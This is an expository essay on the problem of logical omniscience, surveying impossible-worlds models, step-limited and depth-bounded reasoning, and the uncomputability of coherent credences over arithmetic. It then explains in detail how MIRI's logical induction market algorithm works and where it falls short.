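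The approaches start to differ if at least one world the agent considers possible must be logically possible. In the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches, everything the agent knows is true in that world, so he cannot know both p and not-p. With impossible worlds, an agent who knows that he knows q must also know q. This can fail in an awareness model, because what an agent is aware of can vary from world to world. Models based on lists or algorithms have neither restriction, because they do not use worlds to determine what the agent knows.

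Probability makes the difference much larger. An agent's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the open worlds where it is true, so there must be at least one open world. In an awareness model, every open world obeys the laws of logic. Ravi has credence 1 in both p and "if p then q", so he also has credence 1 in q, even though he is not aware of q. Awareness limits what he knows but does not affect his credences, which obey all the probability axioms.

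With impossible worlds, the modeller can give weight 0.6 to the world where q is true and 0.4 to the world where q is missing. Ravi is then certain of p and of "if p then q", but has a credence of only 0.6 in q. The weights still add up to 1, but his credences in a sentence and its negation need not. They add up to less than 1 if some world contains neither, and more than 1 if some world contains both. Apart from their connection with knowledge, the only general constraint on such credences is that they lie between 0 and 1.

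Another drawback, which Elliott (2019) points out in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, is that most of the propositions built from possible and impossible worlds are, in an important sense, inexpressible. For example, if any set of sentences counts as a world, three sentences give eight worlds and 256 sets of worlds. Only three of these sets correspond to one of the sentences, but a probability function assigns a probability to all 256.

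The modeller also has to decide which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting with a rough description of the situation and keeping every world that fits it, which is close to Hacking's idea of personally possible worlds. A quick test can then remove clearly impossible worlds, such as one where 3 is not prime. Ideally, it would remove every world with an obvious contradiction and keep those whose contradictions are well hidden.

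### Why easy steps add up to omniscience

In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring proves that no test can do this if worlds are complete, meaning that for every sentence, a world contains either the sentence or its negation. He calls a world blatantly impossible if one application of a basic inference rule produces a contradiction. If all worlds are complete and none is blatantly impossible, then none is impossible, and the agent is logically omniscient again.

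Suppose the shop's opening hours are more complicated, and a world contains these four sentences:

1. It is Sunday.
2. It is winter.
3. If it is Sunday, then if it is winter, the shop is shut.
4. The shop is not shut.

The contradiction seems slightly hidden, because finding it takes two steps. Sentences 1 and 3 give "if it is winter, the shop is shut". Adding sentence 2 gives "the shop is shut", which contradicts sentence 4. But a complete world also contains either "if it is winter, the shop is shut" or its negation.

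- If it contains the middle sentence, one step from this and sentence 2 gives "the shop is shut", which contradicts sentence 4.
- If it contains the negation, one step from sentences 1 and 3 gives the middle sentence, which contradicts the negation.

Every impossible world contains a contradiction that takes only one step to find. In any such world, some true sentences lead by a proof to a false conclusion. Every sentence in the proof must be either true or false in that world, so however long the proof is, at some step the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If a contradiction counts as blatant only when it takes at most ten steps to find, every impossible world still contains a blatant one, because one-step contradictions still count.

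If worlds can leave some questions open, a world could contain the four sentences but neither the middle sentence nor its negation. No single step would then lead to a contradiction, but if Ravi knows sentences 1 and 3 and considers this world possible, he fails to know something that follows from them in one step. We could prevent this by requiring every world to contain whatever follows in one step from what it already contains. The world would then have to contain the middle sentence, and therefore "the shop is shut", and so on to the end of every proof. Skipper and Bjerring conclude in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that any partial notion of entailment which includes the trivial steps is equivalent to full entailment.

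The same argument works for credences without mentioning worlds. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, consider a chain of sentences, each of which obviously entails the next. If a person's credence never falls from one sentence to the next, her credence in the last is at least as high as in the first, even if it isn't obvious that the first entails the last.

Credences do allow small violations, however. Someone with credence 0.90 in the first sentence of a 100-step chain and 0.50 in the last could drop just 0.004 at each step, so she would be only slightly incoherent at any one of them. A bookmaker could still make a sure profit from any single step, but only 0.4 cents on a $1 bet. A rule that allowed small drops would therefore avoid the collapse, but it would also let people be slightly less confident that it is sunny than that it is sunny and windy.

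Replacing classical logic with a weaker one does not solve the problem, because if every world obeys the weaker logic, the agent is omniscient about that logic instead. Some of these logics allow worlds where a sentence and its negation are both true, but a sensible person would rule out those worlds before any others.

### A boundary that nobody can locate

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, accepts that people miss trivial consequences of what they know, but argues that no particular case of this is ever definite. He compares this to judging when a party guest taking sweets is greedy. Taking three sweets is not greedy and taking 1,000 is, but nobody can name the number where greed begins. Similarly, a student may know the premises of a long proof and clearly not know its conclusion, but nobody can identify the first step she doesn't know.

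Jago ranks impossible worlds by the size of the smallest proof that they are impossible. A world where p and "if p then q" are true and q is false has a rank of 3, because the smallest proof has three parts. A chain of two such steps gives a rank of 5, and a chain of 100 gives 201. Only worlds with high ranks are genuine possibilities for a rational person, but there is no definite rank at which they become so.

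Jago's worlds can also leave a sentence neither true nor false. Suppose a world open to Ravi contains p and "if p then q" but leaves q neither true nor false, where q is "the shop is shut". Ravi knows that the shop is shut if this world is excluded, but not if it is included. Jago's model treats both sets of open worlds as acceptable ways of making Ravi's knowledge precise, so it is indeterminate whether he knows. Jago proves in general that someone who definitely knows some premises never definitely fails to know a trivial consequence of them.

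This is a good account of the student with the long proof. It fits Ravi less well, because he is walking to a shop that he could have worked out was shut, and it seems quite definite that he has not drawn that conclusion. Jago could reply that Ravi knows implicitly that the shop is shut, since he would agree if someone asked him while he was paying attention. That may be right, but we would then need a separate explanation of why he is walking there.

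### What an agent could work out

Another response is to model what people can infer from their beliefs, without assuming they have already inferred it. Bjerring and Skipper do this for all-or-nothing belief in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, and Skipper and Bjerring extend the approach to credences. They put no restrictions on impossible worlds, so an agent's present credences can be as incoherent as the modeller likes. The agent is still logically competent in that it can apply up to n steps of inference from a fixed set of rules.

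After the agent does some reasoning, the model replaces each impossible world they consider with one that contains extra sentences, all of which follow within n steps from those already there. The new world has the same weight as the old one. For example, Ravi's credence in q is 0.6 because he gives the remaining 0.4 to a world that contains p and "if p then q" but not q. One step of reasoning adds q to that world and raises his credence in q to 1.

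Three theorems replace the usual principles of probability. If B follows from A within n steps, the agent can reach a credence in B at least as high as her present credence in A, and she can become certain of B on the supposition that A is true. She can also become certain of any logical truth that has a proof of at most n steps. This does not make her omniscient, because an agent who can take n steps may not be able to take 2n. Conditional probability needs a new definition, because "A and B" can be missing from a world where A and B are both true. Skipper and Bjerring therefore divide the weight of the worlds that contain both A and B by the weight of those that contain B, and Bayes's theorem still holds.

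The theory describes only what an agent could come to believe, so Ravi could walk to the shop every Sunday for the rest of his life without violating it. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago have objected that a theory of rationality should also specify what people ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that someone who drew every conclusion she could would fill her mind with trivialities, and that choosing among possible inferences is not a job for a formal theory. Their reply is reasonable for trivia, but it leaves out easy inferences that matter, such as the one Kelly failed to make, that she was in danger from a bear.

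Counting a proof's steps also doesn't measure how hard the proof is to find. If there are ten possible inferences at each point, a 20-step proof is one of 10^20 possible sequences. Someone who can check the proof in a minute might never find it.

### Beliefs that depend on the question

Elga and Rayo allow one person to have several sets of credences. They give the example of a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter English word ending in MT. Someone who can spell "dreamt" perfectly well may still be stuck. She has the information, but this question does not bring it to mind. They represent such a person with an access table, which gives a separate set of coherent credences for each kind of situation. Part of Ravi's table might look like this:

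| Situation | Credence that the shop is shut |
|---|---|
| A friend asks about Sunday opening hours | 0.99 |
| He notices that he has run out of milk | 0.10 |

In each situation, he does whatever has the highest expected utility according to the credences in that row. This explains both why he sets off for the shop and why he would have answered his friend correctly.

Logical knowledge works the same way. Someone who understands "and" must use it correctly in situations where she is attending to the sentences it connects, but need not do so in every other situation. Each obvious step of a long proof is therefore available in some row of her table, but no single row has to contain them all, so having each step available does not make her logically omniscient. She can work through a proof by attending to new sentences, which makes the logical facts about them available in every row.

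Elga and Rayo apply this to a bet that Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson. The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a long way of saying that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both. If Watson's initial credence in the sentence is 0.3, he expects to gain £25 by accepting straight away. If he expects thinking to settle whether the sentence is true, he expects to gain £28.50 by thinking first, because he can then decline if the sentence is false. He goes through the sentence part by part, sees that it is a contradiction, and declines.

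Jago objects to earlier theories of this kind, in which each fragment of a person's mind is omniscient about its own contents. A student can write all her premises on one page, think about them together, and still miss most of what follows from them. Elga and Rayo can answer that the student has not yet attended to the sentences in the middle of the proof. But this answer relies on worlds where words such as "and" do not have their usual meaning, so someone who is ignorant of logic seems to be ignorant of what the words mean. Elga and Rayo reply that what a person believes about mathematics depends on her whole table rather than on the credences in any one row.

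Elga and Rayo's rule can still require too much. In an example they credit to Dogramaci, a poker player is thinking about whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The rule requires her credence that it will be an ace or a heart to be 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52, but plenty of sensible players haven't done this sum. Elga and Rayo call their model a toy, and expect a realistic account of what is obvious to people to be too messy for a concise formula.

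### Counting suppositions instead of steps

The collapse argument assumes that a chain of trivial steps can reach every logical consequence. Depth-bounded logics, which Marcello D'Agostino, Luciano Floridi and others have developed since 2009, avoid the collapse by denying this. Their simple steps use only information that the agent already has, as when she infers q from p and "if p then q", or from "p or q" and not-p. Many proofs also need suppositions. Suppose someone knows that it is Saturday or Sunday, that the bank is shut if it is Saturday, and that it is shut if it is Sunday. To conclude that the bank is shut, she has to consider both cases:

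1. Suppose it is Saturday. Then the bank is shut.
2. Suppose it is not Saturday. Then it is Sunday, and the bank is shut.
3. The bank is shut in both cases, so it is shut.

The depth of a proof is the largest number of such suppositions nested inside one another, so this proof has depth 1. Peirce's law also has a proof of depth 1, which considers the cases where p is true and where p is false. Someone limited to depth 0 knows no logical truths, because without premises or suppositions she has nothing to start from.

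At depth 0, an agent's information can include everything that follows by simple steps without including everything that follows logically. Bjerring's theorem does not apply, because the information leaves some questions open. For any fixed depth, a computer can determine in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows. As the depth limit rises, the logics approach classical logic. Paolo Baldi and Hykel Hosni have used these logics to define degrees of belief that approximate probabilities.

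These logics suit computers better than people. Even at depth 0, an agent knows the conclusion of any chain of simple steps, even one a million steps long. Ravi's mistake is therefore impossible in these logics, because q follows from what he knows in one simple step.

### Is there a definite state to model?

Jago quotes a 1984 passage in which Robert Stalnaker traces the problem to the concept of information. A fact is informative only if it might have been otherwise. But 89 × 97 could not have been anything except 8,633, so it is hard to say what possibility someone who does not know the answer has failed to rule out. Stalnaker's explanation is that she either lacks information about what a sentence means or has information in one part of her mind that she cannot use in another.

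In a 1991 paper, he also doubted that there is a well-defined state of logical ignorance for a theory to describe. Information can be available for one purpose and not for another. A person can check in under a minute that 89 times 97 is 8,633, but if we ask her for the factors of 8,633, she may have no idea. It is not clear whether she knew the factors before we asked. There is also no sharp line between remembering an answer and working it out very quickly.

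This is a serious objection to a bare list of known sentences, which has to include or exclude each one whatever the agent is doing at the time. It is less serious for theories that specify a question or a number of steps, because "can she answer this question in three steps?" may have a definite answer even if "does she know it?" does not. If Stalnaker is right, the balance that *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* seeks between idealisation and real ability may depend on the model's purpose.

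| Approach | What it keeps | What it loses | What the modeller must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known sentences | Complete freedom to describe what an agent knows | Any connection between what an agent knows and what follows from it | The whole list |
| Awareness | Ordinary possible worlds and the probability axioms | Credences that reflect missed deductions | The sentences the agent is aware of |
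| Algorithmic knowledge | A link between knowledge and computation | A general account that does not depend on the procedure | The agent's procedure |
| Unrestricted impossible worlds | Knowledge as truth in all open worlds, and credences that allow for missed deductions | Any guarantee of logical competence | The impossible worlds and their weights |
| Jago's vague boundary | No definite failures to know trivial consequences | A definite answer about what people know in borderline cases | A measure of how well hidden a contradiction is, and a rough cut-off |
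| Skipper and Bjerring's limited steps | The ability to draw nearby conclusions, and Bayes's theorem | Requirements on present credences, and on which inferences to make | The rules of inference and the number of steps |
| Elga and Rayo's access tables | Coherent credences and expected utility in each situation | A single credence for each person in each claim | The situations, the credences in each, and what is obvious |
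| Depth-bounded logics | All simple inferences, with manageable computation | The possibility of missing a simple inference | The maximum depth |

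## Can a computable method assign sensible probabilities to unproved statements?

In the models of belief discussed so far, somebody has to supply the list of known sentences, the impossible worlds or the number of steps. A program betting on Savage's remote digit of pi needs a rule that produces probabilities without such input. Researchers at MIRI published such a rule in 2016 and called it logical induction. Its credences approach coherence but are never coherent on any given day, and a theorem about arithmetic shows that no program can avoid this.

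### Credences as mixtures of theories

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences that contains everything provable from it. A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either the sentence or its negation. Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, is incomplete. One of the sentences it leaves undecided states that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that coherent credences over such sentences obey the laws of probability, with provability in place of necessary truth. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains that any such credences correspond to a weighted mixture of complete, consistent theories that extend the axioms used in proofs. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it.

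For example, let C be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and let D be "Peano arithmetic is consistent even with C as an extra axiom". D entails C, so the complete theories fall into three groups:

| What the theories contain | Total weight |
|---|---|
| Both C and D | 0.6 |
| C and the negation of D | 0.1 |
| The negations of both | 0.3 |

The credence in C is 0.7 and the credence in D is 0.6. A person with these credences can be unsure of C, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it. But each of the complete theories contains every theorem, so she is certain of every theorem, however long its proof. The complete theories make her logically omniscient in the same way as the possible worlds in Hintikka's models.

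### Why no program can compute coherent credences

Suppose a program could compute coherent credences over arithmetic to any accuracy. A second program could then sort sentences by computing each one's credence to within 0.1 and answering "yes" if the result is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Provable sentences have credence 1, so they get a "yes", and refutable sentences, whose negations are provable, have credence 0, so they get a "no". A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute could get either answer, but the second program always gives one.

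No such sorter can exist, because someone could write a program Q that defeats it:

1. Q uses its own code to write down the sentence "Q outputs 1".
2. Q runs the sorter on this sentence.
3. If the sorter answers "yes", Q outputs 0. If it answers "no", Q outputs 1.

The sorter always returns an answer, so Q always stops, and Peano arithmetic can prove what Q outputs by tracing its steps. If the sorter returns "yes", Q outputs 0, so the sentence is refutable and the answer should have been "no". If it returns "no", Q outputs 1, so the sentence is provable and the answer should have been "yes". The sorter is wrong in both cases, so no program can compute coherent credences over arithmetic.

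The proof also rules out a program that merely keeps every provable sentence above 0.7 and every refutable one below 0.3, since the sorter would work just as well with those thresholds.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the same result with a different argument. They go through the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order and choose either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of the choices above 0. The choices form a complete, consistent theory of arithmetic. A program that could compute the credences could also produce this theory, but Gödel's theorem implies that no program can. Savage and Hacking had complained that logical omniscience is unrealistic, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that, for arithmetic, a computer cannot achieve it even in principle.

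A designer therefore has to choose between computability and coherence. The usual compromise is a program that revises its credences forever. The credences are computable at every step but coherent only in the limit.

A simple program of this kind goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Whenever it finds a refutation it had missed, it goes back and corrects its choices. The corrections to any one sentence eventually stop, but nobody can tell when. This program gives every sentence a credence of 0 or 1, and averaging several versions gives credences in between.

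Mercier and colleagues think this compromise is worth little because it doesn't guarantee how quickly the method becomes accurate. Statisticians also rely on methods that are only guaranteed to work in the long run, but they usually know how quickly the errors shrink as the sample grows.

A program can also easily be right in the limit about what is provable. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out that a program could give every sentence a credence of 0 and change it to 1 on finding a proof. That program would eventually be right about every theorem, but it would be useless to anyone who had to bet before it found the proof.

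### Priors that become coherent in the limit

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a more informative method, which Abram Demski proposed in 2012. The method draws sentences at random, one at a time, with a fixed probability for each sentence. It keeps a sentence only if it is consistent with those already kept. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it is eventually kept. Suppose A is twice as likely to be drawn as "not A", perhaps because it is shorter. If no other sentences had any bearing on A, it would be drawn before "not A" two times out of three, so the credence in A would be 2/3.

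Demski's credences are coherent, and, according to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a program can approximate them better and better. They also give every consistent sentence a positive probability, because each has some chance of coming up first. But the method guarantees nothing about the early approximations. For example, about a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s, but the method's credences about unknown digits may not reflect this before it computes those digits.

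In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues published a prior under which seeing every instance of a general law come out true also raises the credence in that law to 1. However, no program can approximate this prior, even in the limit.

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal, like Hacking's, relaxes the rule that a person must be at least as confident of B as of A when A implies B, so that it applies only after somebody has proved the implication. This makes sense for a reasoner with limited time, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what the credences should be before the proof, when the reasoner may already suspect that the implication holds.

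Updating on logical discoveries creates a further problem, because learning what a statement implies can sharply lower credence in it. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 1/2 in A and in each of ten other sentences, and treats all eleven as independent. She then learns that A implies the first of the ten. If she updates as in Pettigrew's model, her credence in A falls to 1/3. Each further implication she learns halves the odds on A, and once she has learned that A implies all ten, her credence in A is 1/1,025.

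Everything she learned may be true and still have no bearing on A, because the ten sentences may be theorems she hasn't recognised, and every sentence implies a theorem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* argues from this that someone who chooses which implications to reveal can push a credence as far down or up as he likes. Sam Eisenstat later found a way to prevent this manipulation by updating a version of Demski's prior differently. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that the resulting credences still converge to coherent ones.

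### Learning general laws from their instances

Hutter's prior and Demski's each lack something that the other has, and a theorem that Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 explains why. The theorem concerns two kinds of sentence, which logicians call Π1 and Π2. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1 because a computer can check any single case. The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, is Π2 because checking a single case means searching for a pair, and the search might never end.

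It seems reasonable that as a person sees more and more cases of a true Π1 sentence, her credence in it should approach 1. In the abstract of their report, which MIRI released in 2014, Sawin and Demski state that a computable method that meets this requirement and some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low credences, in the limit, to some short true Π2 sentences.

A self-referential sentence shows how the conflict arises. Suppose a program outputs its credences every day, and they converge to coherent values, with the limit being 1 for every true Π1 sentence. Let S be the sentence "for every number m, there is a day after day m when the program's credence in S is below 1/m".

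1. Suppose S is false. Then for some number m, the credence in S is at least 1/m on every day after day m.
2. A computer can check this claim for any single day, so the claim is a true Π1 sentence, and the credence in it approaches 1.
3. The claim entails that S is false, so the credence in S approaches 0. But by step 1 it never falls below 1/m after day m, which is a contradiction.
4. S is therefore true, so the credence in S falls below 1/m for every m. Since it converges, it converges to 0.

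The program ends up giving a true sentence probability 0. A computable method therefore cannot both learn every general law from its instances and give positive probability to every sentence that the axioms don't refute. Demski's prior gives all such sentences positive probability, so there must be true laws whose probability under it does not approach 1, however many instances are checked.

Mercier and colleagues show that a related requirement, Gaifman's condition, is stronger still. It requires the credence in "some number has this property" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the credences in "at least one of the first n numbers has it". A person with coherent credences over arithmetic who meets this condition must give every true sentence a credence of 1 and every false one 0, including truths that the axioms cannot prove. This modest-looking principle of learning therefore demands more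 than knowledge of all logical consequences. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, no formula of arithmetic can even define these credences.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction is designed to assign sensible credences to particular sentences long before anyone can prove or refute them, though it gives up learning every general law. It treats each credence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

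The proofs come from a deductive process, which is any program that adds theorems to a finite list each day. In Garrabrant and colleagues' main example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The market also publishes prices each day, and each price is a fraction between 0 and 1.

A trader is a program that takes the day number n as input and produces a plan for buying and selling shares at that day's prices. Its running time can grow only as fast as some polynomial in n, such as n². The plan can depend on all the prices up to that day, but only continuously, so that a small change in a price never makes an order jump.

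Many of the sentences a trader buys will not be proved or refuted for a long time, so there must be a way to value the trader's shares in the meantime. On any day, a plausible world labels every sentence "true" or "false" in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems on the list true. Such a world may contain a contradiction that the deductive process has not yet exposed. It is much like one of Hacking's personally possible worlds, with the list of theorems in place of a person's own reasoning.

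A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Gains and losses are measured by the value of the trader's cash and shares on every day, in every world that is plausible on that day. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

Suppose a share in Goldbach's conjecture costs $0.55 and a share in its negation costs $0.35. A trader can buy one of each for $0.90. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader is certain to gain $0.10, even if nobody ever settles the conjecture.

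The criterion does not forbid these prices on a single day, or even on a million days. But if the two prices added up to $0.90 or less on infinitely many days, a trader could make the same purchase each time and its gains would have no limit. The total therefore has to get closer and closer to $1. (Strictly, a trader whose orders vary continuously would buy a little when the total is slightly below $1 and more when the gap is wider, but it would still make unlimited gains.)

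Under the Dutch book argument, even one sure loss is irrational, so the student who sold a bet on Peirce's law for $0.70 counts as irrational. Under the new criterion, she can sell any number of these bets while she learns, as long as she eventually stops selling them at that price.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the market values shares by plausible worlds. If a share paid out only when a proof appeared, its price would measure how likely the sentence was to be provable. A share in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove would then be worth nothing, and so would a share in its negation. When plausible worlds determine the value, the two shares are always worth $1 together.

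### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a program that meets the criterion, even though the market has to withstand infinitely many efficient traders. The program has three parts.

**Budgeting the traders.** The first part limits a trader's losses in every plausible world to a fixed budget by scaling down any order that would risk more. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget leaves its strategy unchanged.

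The second part combines all the traders into one. Nobody knows in advance how much a given trader needs to risk, so the pool contains copies of every trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It divides the orders of trader number k with a budget of b dollars by 2^(k+b), so the possible losses of all the copies total at most $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, and so would the pool. The pool starts with a few traders and adds more each day, so each day's computation is finite.

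**Setting the prices.** The last part looks for prices at which the pool cannot make a significant profit. It can do this because it has the pool's plan, which specifies the pool's trades at any prices. Suppose on some day the pool trades shares in only one sentence, buying if the price is below $0.60 and selling if it is above. At $0.60 the pool does not trade, so it gains nothing. If the pool would buy even at $1, setting the price at $1 also leaves it with no gain, because a share is never worth more than that.

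With many sentences, each price can affect the orders for all the others. A rule can raise each price when the pool is buying and lower it when the pool is selling, keeping it between $0 and $1. If the rule is continuous, a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in the early twentieth century guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool cannot gain. The program searches for fractions close enough to them to limit the pool's gain on day n to 2^−n dollars. The pool can then never make more than $1 in total, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

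Brouwer's theorem applies only because orders vary continuously with prices. Like the device that reverses an agent's predictions, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below $0.50" makes every price wrong. If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50 would leave the market with no stable price, but a continuous trader switches gradually and at some price does neither. The prices of a series of such sentences, one for each day, approach $0.50.

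### Theorems about the prices

Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion has many other properties. Nearly every proof shows that if the prices lacked the property in question, some efficient trader could make unlimited gains.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.50 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high.

The limiting prices are coherent. Suppose the price of a theorem settled at $0.95. Once the theorem was on the list, a trader could buy a share every day and gain about $0.05 each time. The possibility of similar trades ensures that when two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the limiting prices of A and B. The limiting prices are therefore one of Gaifman's weighted mixtures of complete theories.

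Demski's prior also achieves everything described so far. The more distinctive theorems are about prices long before the limit. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs. Each input can be proved separately by running the program, but the running time grows so fast that the deductive process finds the first proof after one day, the second after ten days and the third after a hundred.

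Sentence number n states that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of sentence n on day n approaches $1, although its proof may not arrive for billions of years. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences below a price such as $0.95, wait for each one to be proved, and then buy again. Prices also approach $1 in this way for any other series of provable sentences that a program can write down quickly. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked many of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims and came to trust the later ones before he could verify them.

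The prices also become consistent with the relations between sentences, even when nobody knows which of the sentences are true. On a given input, the program outputs exactly one of 0, 1 and 2, so the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" soon add up to about $1, even though they don't yet show which is true. If exactly three of every seven sentences in some series are true, the seven prices add up to about $3. This removes many of the small inconsistencies that worried Savage and Hacking, but only after the prices have had time to adjust to the pattern.

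Calibration means that about 80% of the sentences priced near $0.80 are true, and likewise for other prices. A logical inductor is calibrated in the long run on any series of similarly priced sentences where the proportion of true ones settles down. The proportion doesn't always settle down. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block has its own remote digit of pi. All the sentences in the block are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of $0.50 is sensible for each sentence. But if the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the sentences so far are true. If the fifth block is false, the figure drops to 9%. The prices will look badly calibrated nearly all the time, although nobody with the same resources could have done better.

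The market assigns sensible prices to claims about Savage's digits of pi. Let sentence n be the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit is so remote that no one can compute it by day n. Suppose also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a series of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of sentence n on day n approaches $0.10, which is the value that seemed right in Savage's example. The same holds for each of the other nine values. Once the deductive process has worked out the digit, the price moves to $0 or $1. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, though most mathematicians would expect it.

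If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price always settles strictly between $0 and $1. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price falls to $0.50, another at $0.25, and so on, halving the price each time. If the price approached 0, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world, without ever spending more than $1.

This open-mindedness makes logical induction subject to Sawin and Demski's limit. For every n, the market eventually gives a price near $1 to the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction that uses at most n symbols." But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never reaches $1, even in the limit, because the axioms do not prove it.

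A similar result holds for programs that never stop. If the axioms are too weak to prove that such a program runs for ever, the price of "it eventually stops" stays above 0. But the price on day n of "it stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable function f, however fast f grows. The market doesn't solve the halting problem, which is undecidable, but its prices give good reason not to wait for such a program to stop.

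The limiting prices can also deal with empirical evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues add to the language a series of new symbols that the axioms leave unconstrained, each standing for one observed bit. The limiting prices then give any string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the credence that Solomonoff's agent gives it. A logical inductor reaches this bound given unlimited time, even though it starts without that agent's knowledge of what every program outputs.

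### What logical induction gives up

The prices are incoherent every day, because a program computes each day's prices and, by the sorting argument, no program can compute coherent ones. In the algorithm above, only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on any given day, so nearly every sentence and its negation are both priced at $0.

The criterion doesn't limit how bad the prices may be on a particular day either. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices to $0 on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains from one day's errors. The criterion therefore applies to reasoning that goes on forever, and can't be used to tell whether a credence of 0.7 is reasonable today.

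The theorems also give no useful bound on when errors end. "The price of sentence n on day n approaches $1" means that the price stays above $0.99 after some day, but that day could be too late to be useful. For the limiting prices, no better algorithm could provide such a bound. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence, a day from which its price stays within 0.1 of the limit. The price on that day would then approximate a coherent credence to within 0.1, which is enough to build the impossible sorter.

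The construction shows how loose the guarantee is. The pool can gain at most $1, and its other members can lose at most $2 between them, so any one scaled-down copy can gain at most $3. But trader number 40 with a budget of $1 has its orders divided by 2^41. Under the proof's bound, the full-sized trader could therefore take more than $6 trillion from the market before the mispricing ended.

The running time is equally discouraging. Every day the program has to simulate more traders and find prices for more sentences, and these prices can affect one another. The simplest method is to try every combination of prices, but even 20 sentences priced in whole cents have about 10^40 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and add that it does not decide which questions are worth thinking about. They also leave open whether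 it helps with old evidence or with statements about what would follow from something impossible. Later theories of rational choice for bounded agents build on ideas similar to the algorithm's.

Another complaint is that the algorithm gives no reasons for its prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The price of a conjecture results from the orders of a huge number of traders, and nobody can tell from it how much a newly proved lemma should count. Yet they begin the paper by asking how much Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture.

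More recent work has not produced a replacement for logical induction, at least for assigning credences to every sentence of arithmetic at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, raises the problem when discussing programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other. Such a search either finds a proof within its resource limit or does not, and in the meantime it gives no measure of how likely the statement is to be true. The paper presents logical induction as one way to measure this.

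Mercier and colleagues look for something like logical induction, though they do not discuss it. They say they are unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logic, and suggest starting from impossible worlds. An agent would not need to know every theorem, but would need to be certain of B once it had learned both A and "A implies B", which is close to the limited competence that Skipper and Bjerring describe. Their complaint about methods with only long-run guarantees would also apply to logical induction, since the price of a sentence may be far from its limit on any day that matters. In one respect the complaint is too harsh, because it treats only the limit as valuable. The price of about $0.10 for an uncomputed digit of pi is useful because it differs from the limiting price, which is $0 or $1.

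A logical inductor puts more weight on the methods that have predicted well so far, so its confidence in a statement depends on their track record. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) instead considers estimating a quantity from an argument about it, which may fall short of a proof. This approach presumes that two expressions are independent until an argument shows that they are connected. For example, about one number in ln(n) is prime near a large number n. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in every (ln n)² numbers. Near a billion, where ln(n) is about 20.7, that is roughly one pair per 430 numbers. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which makes it more likely that both are prime, and someone who notices this can revise the estimate and say why.

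## What can be had from a fixed amount of computation?

Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't help someone who has a minute to decide on a bet. She needs what I. J. Good, in a 1977 essay on computer chess, called a "dynamic" probability, one that can change through thinking, without new evidence. A chess player's probability that a move wins is dynamic because it changes as she looks further ahead, while the board stays the same.

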